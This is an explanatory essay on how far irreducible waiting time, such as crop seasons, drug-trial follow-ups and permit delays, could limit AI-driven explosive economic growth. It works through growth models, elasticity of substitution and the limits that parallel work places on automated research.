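# How much of economic output depends on waiting time that cannot be shortened

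## What it means for output to depend on calendar time

Economic output is the value of the goods and services that people and firms produce. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to break this pattern once it can do most of the work that people now do. A common reply is that much of the economy has to wait. Wheat takes a season to grow, concrete has to harden, doctors running a drug trial must follow their patients for months, and planning offices take time to issue permits. The strength of this reply depends on the gated share, which is the share of output whose expansion is held back by waiting time that more labour, capital or intelligence cannot shorten.

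Growth about ten times faster than recent rates is called explosive growth, though definitions differ slightly. *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a printed debate between an economist and an AI researcher, defines it as at least ten times the past century's annual growth rate, sustained for a decade, or roughly 20 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also uses 30 percent but measures it from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. In the debate, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

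Forecasts of growth from AI still differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote AI insiders who expect growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, 30 percent, and even an economy that doubles annually in the 2030s. The two economists think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, even though they are very optimistic about what AI systems will be able to do. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, which the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares with the roughly 5 percent that US growth reached during the spread of the internet in the late 1990s. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent in each of five groups, including employees of AI companies.

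### Slow for other reasons

Some of this scepticism rests on reasons other than waiting. Clancy lists scarce raw materials, missing training data, licensing rules, audiences who want human performers, and contests such as advertising, where extra intelligence on both sides cancels out. Clancy concedes that no single item would prevent explosive growth, and bases the case on their combined effect. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that large governmental and subsidised sectors will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. In the model of the economists Jones and Tonetti, people perform a task until machines become productive enough to take it over, and the task itself need not be slow.

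All of these belong to the slow share, the share of output or tasks that AI does not speed up in a given model, for any reason. The slow share includes the gated share and is usually larger, so we can't infer much about waiting from a figure for it. Erdil and Besiroglu call their version *f*, the fraction of tasks that AI cannot cheaply automate, and try values of 5, 10 and 25 percent. They also use *f* for work that customers want humans to do and for decisions that people must keep because they cannot trust the AI. They admit that they "do not have good information" on what value would be plausible.

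A model that counts only unautomated tasks as slow would also miss the waiting time in fully automated production. An orchard that robots run from planting to picking has no unautomated tasks left, but its trees still take years to bear fruit.

### Why a long wait need not hold back output

Latency is the time from the start of a process to its result, and throughput is the amount produced per unit of time. A crop that needs six months from sowing to harvest has a latency of six months. Its throughput might be 1,000 tonnes a year from 100 fields with one harvest each. Sowing 200 fields would raise that to 2,000 tonnes, though the crop would still take six months to grow. With enough land, seed and machinery, the farm could double its output again the following year. The existence of slow processes is therefore not enough to show that waiting time limits output.

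*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes doubling time from generation time, which is how long it takes to produce the next round of AI systems from the present one. If generation time has a fixed minimum, output can still grow at an ever-increasing rate, because the factor by which each round exceeds the last can keep rising. But output cannot become infinite by a finite date.

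Waiting becomes a constraint when steps must follow one another. A breeder who wants a better variety grows one generation, picks the best plants and sows their seed. More fields provide more candidates in each generation, but the generations still come one at a time. Besiroglu argues that, in cases like this, spending more can often save time. A rich enough economy, he says, could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, rather than launch one, watch it explode and redesign it for next year.

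Running tests in parallel can shorten a search, but it requires more tests. Suppose a researcher wants to find the point at which a treatment begins to work, and there are 1,024 possible answers arranged in order. Halving the range each time takes ten tests in ten rounds. Running 31 tests at once in each round takes two rounds and 62 tests in all. Finishing in one round takes 1,023 tests. If each round lasts a year, an economy with ample resources might well choose the two-year plan. But this works only because the researcher can list every candidate beforehand. It helps much less when the researcher needs the first result to think of the second experiment, and Clancy calls the hope of large savings from parallel testing speculative.

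A wait also ties up capital. A farmer pays for seed and wages at sowing and has no income from the crop until harvest. If a business spends $10 million a year, paying for each batch at the start of its wait, a six-month wait ties up $5 million at any moment and a three-year wait ties up $30 million. Doubling throughput doubles the capital tied up.

In other cases, each investment depends on the result of the last, as when next year's seed comes out of this year's harvest. The growth rate then depends on both the length of the wait and the size of the payoff. If a project takes five years and returns twice what went into it, the capital of an owner who reinvests everything grows by about 15 percent a year. If it returns four times what went into it over the same five years, the capital grows by about 32 percent a year.

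### Biological, physical and regulatory waits

Irreducible time is the shortest time a process can take with given technology and rules, both of which can change. The time a process takes today is a poor guide to this minimum.

Biological waits come from the pace of living things. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. He suggests that a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. But he treats many such limits as firm only in the short run. Better methods might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, so that a project could avoid the wait for animal experiments even though the animals' biology would be as slow as before.

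Physical waits vary more in how much they can be shortened. Builders already use heat and additives to make concrete harden sooner, but no technology will get a signal across an ocean faster than light. Most chemical reactions and manufacturing steps fall between these two, and the time they take now depends partly on physics and partly on how much speed people have so far found worth paying for.

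A legislature could in principle abolish a regulatory wait very quickly. Clancy expects governments to revise their rules for a world with advanced AI, but slowly, because the revisions must pass through democratic politics. Besiroglu replies that the potential gains would create powerful incentives to remove or get around the rules. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent, but their estimate covers restrictions on AI itself, not delays such as the time it takes to get a bridge approved.

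Real cases often mix the kinds of waiting. A regulator may require a drug trial to follow patients for three months. Repealing the requirement would bring the drug to market earlier, but nobody would learn its three-month effect any sooner.

People who work with these delays do not always distinguish latency from throughput. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), one expert rated an experiment's three-month follow-up after an intervention as a crucial limit. This is latency, because extra staff would not shorten the wait. Another expert gave the same rating to taking blood from 200 people, saying that ethics and the speed of a blood draw set a definite time. Nobody can hurry a single draw, but with more nurses and clinics the 200 draws could happen side by side, so most of that delay looks like a shortage of throughput.

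### Production, investment and research

Waiting can affect an economy through current production, investment or research, with quite different consequences. In current production, it mainly delays the response to change. A distillery that ages its whisky for twelve years can meet a sudden rise in demand only with whisky it has already aged, but if it had foreseen the rise twelve years earlier, it could have filled more barrels then. Output can therefore grow steadily even when these waits are very long.

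A given delay in investment, such as the time construction takes, slows growth more the faster the economy would otherwise grow. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment catch up only gradually with the money people set aside for it. When the typical delay equals one divided by the growth rate that would prevail without delays, growth falls to about 62 percent of that rate. They consider the effect small enough to ignore beside their other uncertainties. That seems reasonable if growth without delays would be far above their threshold for explosive growth, but less so if it would be close. For example, with a delay of a little over three years, their formula reduces growth of 3 percent a year to about 2.7 percent, but reduces growth of 30 percent to between 18 and 19 percent, well below the threshold.

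The crop-field argument fails for research. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to making goods at least doubles the goods, whereas two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only as far as the work divides into different useful pieces that people or machines can do at the same time and then combine. Trammell's example is a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

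Amodei grants that some discoveries must wait for earlier ones but thinks that many, perhaps most, of the important ones in biology are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. If so, long experiments would delay the first results but have less effect on how often results arrive after that. Research can also wait on investment. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that some kinds of technological progress might not accelerate until the physical infrastructure for running experiments is in place.

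### A share of what?

People who agree on which activities have to wait can still disagree about what share of output depends on waiting, because "depends" has at least three meanings in this literature.

One way to measure how much output depends on calendar time is by the slow sectors' share of spending. Economists use spending shares to compare sectors because, with few assumptions, a sector's contribution to overall productivity growth is proportional to its revenue. The forum post *parrotrobot's shortform* describes an economy as "11% bottlenecked" on a sector that makes up 11 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, applies similar reasoning to software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, so making all software free would raise output only by a limited amount. Clancy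 expects sectors that AI makes very cheap to shrink as a share of GDP, which would leave the slow sectors with a larger share than they have today.

Dependence on calendar time can also mean a share of project time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a research project's timeline. Doing both a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

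The remaining meaning is a share of the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest possible finishing date. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that 10 percent of scientific labour is insight that must come in sequence, and infers that AI can speed up science about tenfold at most, however many agents are used. That inference requires the 10 percent to be a share of the chain, but the paper states it as a share of labour. The paper also counts running assays as routine work that AI can accelerate, even though biological waits slow assays down.

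A hypothetical project shows how much the three can differ. A seed company spends eight years developing a new variety, with three years in the laboratory followed by five consecutive growing seasons. A two-year soil survey, which is also mostly waiting, runs during the growing seasons. The laboratory work accounts for 80 percent of the budget.

| Meaning of "share" | Waiting as a share of the project | Speed-up it would suggest if all else were instant |
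|---|---|---|
| Spending | 20% | 5 times |
| Time, adding up every activity | 7 of 10 years, or 70% | 1.4 times |
| Longest chain of dependent steps | 5 of 8 years, or 62.5% | 1.6 times |

If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the company would have its variety after five years instead of eight, so the true speed-up would be 1.6 times. Speeding up the soil survey would not deliver the variety any sooner. Nobody can map the chain of steps as clearly for a whole economy, which is one reason writers use spending instead.

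National accounts sort output by industry and by type of spending, but they do not record how long each product took to make or how much of that time was irreducible. No official statistic gives the gated share, and nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of it. Research on the quantities needed to estimate it is also scarce. The research group Epoch AI writes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody tries to estimate how long a specific technology would take to develop with abundant AI workers, and it could think of only one public attempt, on energy production. Trammell writes that the question of how fast the capacity to run research in parallel can improve has "barely been studied". The limitations listed in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, include its single measure of computing power, which cannot represent steps that no amount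 of parallel hardware will speed up. The available numbers are therefore stand-ins, such as the share of tasks that AI does not automate, the share of capital that consists of buildings, or experts' ratings of how much biology limits their work.

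## How a slow share of the economy limits growth in theory

A slow activity holds back the rest of the economy only if people cannot make do with more of something else. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. If machines make unlimited bread and cheese but people still have to assemble the sandwiches by hand, the supply of sandwiches grows only as fast as assembly does. If people were just as happy to eat the bread and cheese separately, the slow step would not matter.

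The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Suppose one good doubles in price relative to another. If σ is 0.5, buyers cut their use of it relative to the other good by only about 30 percent, so its share of their spending rises. If σ is one, spending shares don't change. If σ is above one, buyers switch away from the more expensive good enough that its share falls.

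### The ceiling on output

Growth models usually build this in through a constant-elasticity production function, a formula in which σ stays the same however much of each thing the economy produces. Divide the economy into a slow part, with a share s of today's spending, and a fast part with the rest. Let A be the output of the slow part, B the output of the fast part and Y total output, all as multiples of today's levels. Then

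Y = [s × A^(−r) + (1 − s) × B^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Total output is a kind of average of A and B. When σ is below one, the smaller of the two has more influence on the average, and its influence grows as σ falls. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same kind of formula to many tasks, which they call weak links because even infinite output of some cannot make up for a shortage of another.

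Now let the slow part stand still, so that A = 1, while the fast part grows without limit. With σ below one, r is positive, so B^(−r) shrinks towards zero and the second term vanishes. That leaves s^(−1/r), which in terms of σ is

maximum Y = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/s. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law in computing, where a program can run at most 1/s times faster if a fraction s of its running time cannot be shortened. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's output.

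| Slow share s | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 100 million |
| 5% | 2.7 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 5 | 625 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 39 |

With a slow share of 10 percent, the most output can grow is about twofold if the elasticity σ is 0.25, but ten-thousandfold if σ is 0.8. The difference is so large because the formula raises 1/s to a power that depends on σ, which is one third in the first case and four in the second. The elasticity can easily matter more than the share. An economy with a slow share of 40 percent and σ of 0.8 has more room to grow than one with a slow share of 1 percent and σ of 0.25. Erdil and Besiroglu treat values of σ from 0.45 to 0.87 as plausible, but this range comes from studies of substitution between capital and labour in the US economy, which may differ from substitution between slow and fast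 tasks. Across that range, a slow share of 10 percent limits output to between about 7 times and about 5 million times its current level.

Output can reach the largest of these numbers only if the fast part grows enormously. If the fast part grows only tenfold and the slow share is 10 percent, output rises to 2.1, 5.3 or 7.4 times its starting level at the three elasticities in the table. The elasticity matters little when the fast part is small to begin with. Software makes up 2 percent of the US economy, and if it became unlimited while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by 0.7, 2 or 8 percent at the same three elasticities.

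If output can rise at most tenfold, growth can still be explosive, but only briefly. Output would have to grow by an average of about 26 percent a year to reach that ceiling in 10 years, or about 12 percent a year to reach it in 20. At 30 percent a year, it would reach the ceiling in less than nine years.

The ceiling is higher if the slow part can absorb the workers and machines that automation frees elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this in their main calculation. With a slow share of 10 percent and σ of 0.5, they get a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one. Their formula, s^(−1/(1−σ)), gives the ceiling in the table multiplied by 1/s. The assumption is reasonable for work that is slow only because AI does not do it. If parents insist on human teachers, for instance, former accountants can retrain as teachers. But it does not suit the gated share, since more labour and capital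 cannot shorten those waits.

In the case Erdil and Besiroglu regard as pessimistic, with a slow share of 25 percent and σ of one third, output rises eightfold if freed resources help the slow part but only doubles if they do not. Spread over ten years, these increases amount to growth of 23 percent and 7 percent a year.

### When the slow part grows too

Few activities have no growth at all. In the formula above, the growth rate of total output is an average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by their current shares of spending. The slow part becomes more expensive as it falls behind, and when σ is below one, its share of spending rises. Eventually it takes up nearly all spending, and total output grows at about the slow part's rate.

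As Davidson points out, agriculture was once a very large share of GDP, and its productivity largely determined how fast the economy grew. Farming then improved so much that people in rich countries had plenty of food. Agriculture's share of GDP fell, and further improvements now add little to total growth.

As an illustration, suppose that σ is 0.5, the fast part grows by 30 percent a year and the slow part by 2 percent.

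| Slow share today | Growth in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 14.2% | 3.8% | 170 times today's |
| 10% | 26.5% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 18 times today's |
| 40% | 17.1% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 4.5 times today's |

All three economies end up growing at 2 percent a year. Cutting the slow share from 10 percent to 1 percent makes people much richer by prolonging the boom by about ten years, but it doesn't change that final rate. The size of the slow share can also determine whether the boom counts as explosive. Growth stays above 20 percent for 16 years in the economy with the 1 percent share and for six years in the one with the 10 percent share, but never reaches 20 percent in the one with the 40 percent share. If the slow part could grow by 10 percent a year, all three economies would settle at 10 percent growth.

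The elasticity also affects how long the boom lasts. If the slow share starts at 10 percent, the slow part takes up half of all spending after three years at σ = 0.25, about nine years at σ = 0.5, and 36 years at σ = 0.8.

A bottleneck of this kind should therefore show up as a rising share of spending. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that the share for natural resources is below 5 percent and not appreciably rising, and conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They also model the milder case of σ equal to one, in which a fixed supply of land slows growth without capping output. With a land share of 5 percent and machines that can do all the work, their model economy grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times as fast before automation. The same check would be worth making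 for waiting, but no one records how much people spend on it.

The slow share can also shrink. Davidson imagines an economy that automates half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds of the rest in the second and three quarters of the rest in the third. The unautomated share falls to 50 percent, then about 17 percent, then about 4 percent. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises to 2, then 6, then 24 times the original output, so growth can keep accelerating even though some tasks always remain unautomated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

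Most of the gain from reducing the slow share comes when that share is already small. At σ = 0.5, reducing it from 50 to 49 percent raises the ceiling by 2 percent, while reducing it from 2 to 1 percent doubles the ceiling. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks and finds that progress is limited by the slower of two improvements and accelerates only if both are fast enough. One is an increase in the share of tasks AI can do, which sets the ceiling. The other is an increase in the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing power, which determines how close researchers come to the ceiling.

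The share of output that depends on waiting falls only if people find a way to shorten the wait or do without it, so automation alone does not reduce that share.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Whether a slow activity limits growth depends on how badly people need more of it as they get richer. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests that likely bottlenecks include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price does not rise without limit. His suggested examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

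Waits that cannot be shortened differ in how much they limit growth. A twelve-year wait for whisky may be impossible to shorten, but if whisky is supplementary, the rest of the economy can still grow faster than whisky production. A season's wait for grain could limit growth much more, at least if farmers cannot make up for it by planting more land.

Restrepo then assumes that computers, directing machines where necessary, can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. Output growth at that pace would be close to explosive. But the model has no delay between doing the work and getting the result. It also takes the growth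 of computing power as given, so it leaves out the time needed to build chip factories and power stations.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical bottlenecks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking and grasping, can take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, automating a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power as automating a mental one. With computing power growing by about 22 percent a year, the economy automates the mental task after 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92.

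Bara also considers physical tasks that computers can never take over. These tasks do not stop growth, because Bara combines mental and physical work with σ equal to one. If each has a weight of one half and the amount of physical work stays constant, output grows about half as fast as computing power. With σ at 0.5 and the same starting shares, output could at most double. Bara's physical share measures work that is expensive to automate, which may not involve any waiting.

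### How two early assessments handled bottlenecks

In 2021, the leading bottleneck argument came from a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which one essential task that nobody can improve eventually holds back everything else. Davidson accepted the logic that year but argued that growth could be very fast for a while first. For example, if people always want human carers, output of everything else could grow rapidly until care takes up a large part of spending. The growth table above shows this pattern.

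Davidson separately considered practical bottlenecks, including regulation, mining and transporting materials, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. Davidson argued that there would be huge incentives to remove them, that some businesses already grow by 30 percent a year and that biological populations can grow faster. Davidson put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at less than half, but admitted having spent "very little time" on the question. The examples show that some things can grow that fast, but the limit on the whole economy's growth depends on the slowest-growing things it needs.

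Davidson also treated it as evidence that no essential task has yet permanently stopped productivity growth, although the economy contains a huge number of such tasks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an activity that can expand by 3 percent a year would hardly have slowed an economy growing at 2 or 3 percent, but it could hold back one that would otherwise grow at 30 percent.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections to explosive growth. They gave five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance of blocking it and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeds would be between 9 and 57 percent. They warn against multiplying the odds this way, because a single cause, such as a low σ, would strengthen several objections at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if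 AI can do most or all tasks.

None of the nine objections is about waiting itself. The closest is about inputs that people cannot easily increase. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could expand about a thousandfold and built-up land roughly a hundredfold, and conclude that these limits would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise over 20 years is about 26 percent a year, slightly below their own threshold for explosive growth. More importantly, these estimates show how far output could expand, not how quickly. Apart from their model of investment delays, their evidence on speed is China, which has sustained growth of around 10 percent and had single years of around 15 percent. They see no strong reason why AI could not help to double the 15 percent figure.

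Erdil and Besiroglu also object that many arguments against explosive growth "lack quantitative specificity". That was largely fair at the time. Davidson gave one overall probability for his list of practical bottlenecks and did not estimate how much output each might hold back. Jones and Tonetti have since fitted a weak-link model to US data, so the objection no longer applies to the whole field. It does apply to part of Erdil and Besiroglu's own reply, where they suggest that people will insist on human labour for 5 to 10 percent of tasks but give no measurement to support that range.

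### The knife-edge objection

The policy writer Hammond replied to both assessments in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Hammond mainly criticises a family of models in which output depends on technology and on capital raised to some power. Once AI workers count as capital, human labour drops out of the formula. If the power is exactly one, investment alone can keep output growing steadily forever. If it is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity. Hammond calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

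Erdil and Besiroglu's result is less fragile than this suggests. Their model also includes the gains from research, which they set at 0.32 based on a study of the US economy. Growth accelerates if this number and the power on capital add up to more than one, so any power above 0.68 is enough. Davidson raises the same objection against steady exponential growth, which in many growth models requires a parameter to take one exact value.

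Hammond has a better case against the 0.32 estimate itself, which researchers made in an economy growing at ordinary rates. Hammond expects the value to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more productive as it expands, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with those. Time also limits consumption, since even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy.

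A slow share can end the acceleration without any parameter having to take an exact value. In the formula for total output, the fast part's share of spending corresponds to the power on capital. Suppose the slow part starts at 10 percent of spending, its output does not grow, and σ is 0.5. The fast part's share then starts at 90 percent, above the 68 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu need, but falls below 68 percent once the fast part has grown to a little over four times its original size. Hammond similarly expects a temporary speed-up, possibly a dramatic one, that never sustains growth of 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the acceleration might be short and might end before growth reaches 30 percent.

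## Models of research whose steps must follow one another

Economists who study AI and growth mostly describe research with one equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R^a ÷ A^b

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The power a is usually between zero and one, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress but does not double it, partly because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The power b is above zero because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Economists call this approach semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only while something outside it, such as a growing population, supplies more researchers. Trammell's *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists well-known works that use this approach, including Davidson's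 2021 report and Trammell and Korinek's review.

The equation has no minimum time, so with enough researchers technology can improve at any speed. For example, if technology improves by 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years. With a equal to 0.5, diminishing returns mean that doubling it in one year would take about 1,200 times as many researchers. Doubling it in a week would take about 3 million times as many, and in ten minutes about 3 trillion times as many. These figures leave out that ideas get harder to find along the way. The lack of a minimum time hardly mattered while the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year, but it matters a great deal in forecasts where AI multiplies research effort a millionfold.

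Forecasters also use the equation to judge whether AI could improve itself at an increasing rate. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research on AI software. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 2^a, but new ideas become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2^b. Progress therefore accelerates if a is larger than b. If software efficiency has improved at a steady rate, the ratio of a to b equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so a is larger if efficiency has grown faster than effort.

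### How much research can run at once

In July 2026 Trammell proposed a model that adds the missing limit. Research effort in the equation gives way to usable research:

usable research = the smaller of R and P

P stands for parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do the pieces at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. One example is a simulation of a production line that is accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power. If P is smaller than R, adding researchers achieves nothing until someone improves P.

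Once AI has taken over research, the outcome depends on how quickly P improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which are easier to compare with some invented numbers. Suppose each doubling of technology makes further progress twice as hard but quadruples the available research effort. Suppose also that a is one, the first doubling takes 12 months, and P is the tighter limit from the start unless it keeps up with research effort.

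| Growth of P with each doubling of technology | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, keeping up with research effort | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | 24 months |
| Threefold | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 … | 35 months |
| Twofold, just offsetting harder ideas | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 120 months |

When P keeps up, technology would become infinite after 24 months, as in the standard model. When P triples, the explosion still happens but takes 36 months. When P only doubles, technology keeps growing at a constant rate, which may well be higher than before AI took over the research.

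Trammell thinks that P has usually grown fast enough in the past for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. If so, we can learn from historical data what happens when the number of researchers grows, but little about how fast P can grow. The usual test for runaway progress can then rule out an explosion but not confirm one. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, neither model produces an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If software has improved faster, whether an explosion occurs depends on P.

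Trammell names two limits on parallel work in AI research. The first, the serial depth of experiments, is a case of irreducible time. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, will shorten each run. A laboratory could not avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

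The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Better organisation could fix this, so it isn't the kind of waiting that the gated share measures. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell writes that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore produce a large one-time jump in P, but that P would have to keep growing afterwards for progress to keep accelerating.

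AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance if each copy of a model had better judgement about which experiments to run. More variety among the copies would also help, because at present they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

How fast P improves is the key number in this model, but there is hardly any evidence on it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and suggests using the problem of making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The experiment would need careful design, because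 progress can also slow when the easy improvements run out.

Another approach would be to check which past improvements to NanoGPT work only on top of earlier ones. Those had to wait, while the others could have come at the same time. Neither method would give much guidance on biology or engineering, since a NanoGPT training run takes minutes and many experiments in those fields take months.

### Bottlenecks among research tasks

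In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of the weak-link models, treats research as a set of tasks. A laboratory has a fixed budget and wants the fastest possible progress towards a goal, such as a cancer drug or a better solar cell. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. The elasticity of substitution σ again measures the strength of the bottlenecks, though Jones writes it in terms of θ, with σ = 1/(1 − θ).

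Jones takes two of the inputs from data. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of spending on research and development (R&D) goes to things other than labour. Jones bases the strength of the bottlenecks on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median θ of about −1, equivalent to a σ of 0.5. This estimate is indirect, because the study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with better or worse machines. Jones also argues from experience that σ must be low. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, yet understanding of economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

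In the main example, machines already perform half of all research tasks, a starting value that Jones assumes. Let m be the factor by which machines improve at the tasks they do, and u the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. With these values Jones's formula becomes

speed-up = [⅔ × ((1 − u/2)/√m + u)]^(−2)

If AI takes over 80 percent of the human tasks, u is 0.2. If machines also become ten times as productive, the term in square brackets comes to about 0.32, and research goes about 9.6 times as fast. If machines instead became a hundred times as productive without taking over any new tasks, research would go only about twice as fast.

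As m grows without limit, the formula approaches (⅔ × u)^(−2), which gives the middle column of the table. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation, these limits are high partly because the resources AI frees can move to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli finds a limit of the same form for AI research. The right-hand column illustrates the case where the laboratory cannot speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them, which changes the power from −2 to −1.

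| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up in Jones's model | Greatest speed-up if money cannot speed up the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. With unlimited machine productivity, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to reach that speed. That share rises to 85 percent if the remaining tasks cannot absorb more money.

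There is little evidence on how many tasks AI could take over. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes through 14 tasks from an official US description of the work of medical scientists and guesses that only six need just abstract reasoning. If the tasks counted equally and AI took over only those six, the greatest possible speed-up would be about sevenfold in Jones's model, or 2.6-fold if money could not speed up the other eight. The count probably understates what AI can do, since the other eight include planning studies, which requires no laboratory work.

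Even the first row of the table may overstate the gain, because the third of R&D spending that does not go to labour includes buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI can do only half of this non-labour work, perfecting that half would make research 1.44 times as fast. Jones does not dismiss gains of this size. If US productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years.

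Jones measures bottlenecks as shares of spending, and no step in the model takes a fixed amount of time. Doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress in every field, however strong its bottlenecks. A field that spends 5 percent of its money on a ten-year trial would therefore appear to have almost no bottleneck. Jones does warn of a "double bottleneck", in which bottlenecks slow individual fields and the slow fields then hold back the whole economy, because it combines the results of many fields.

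### Fast search and slow testing

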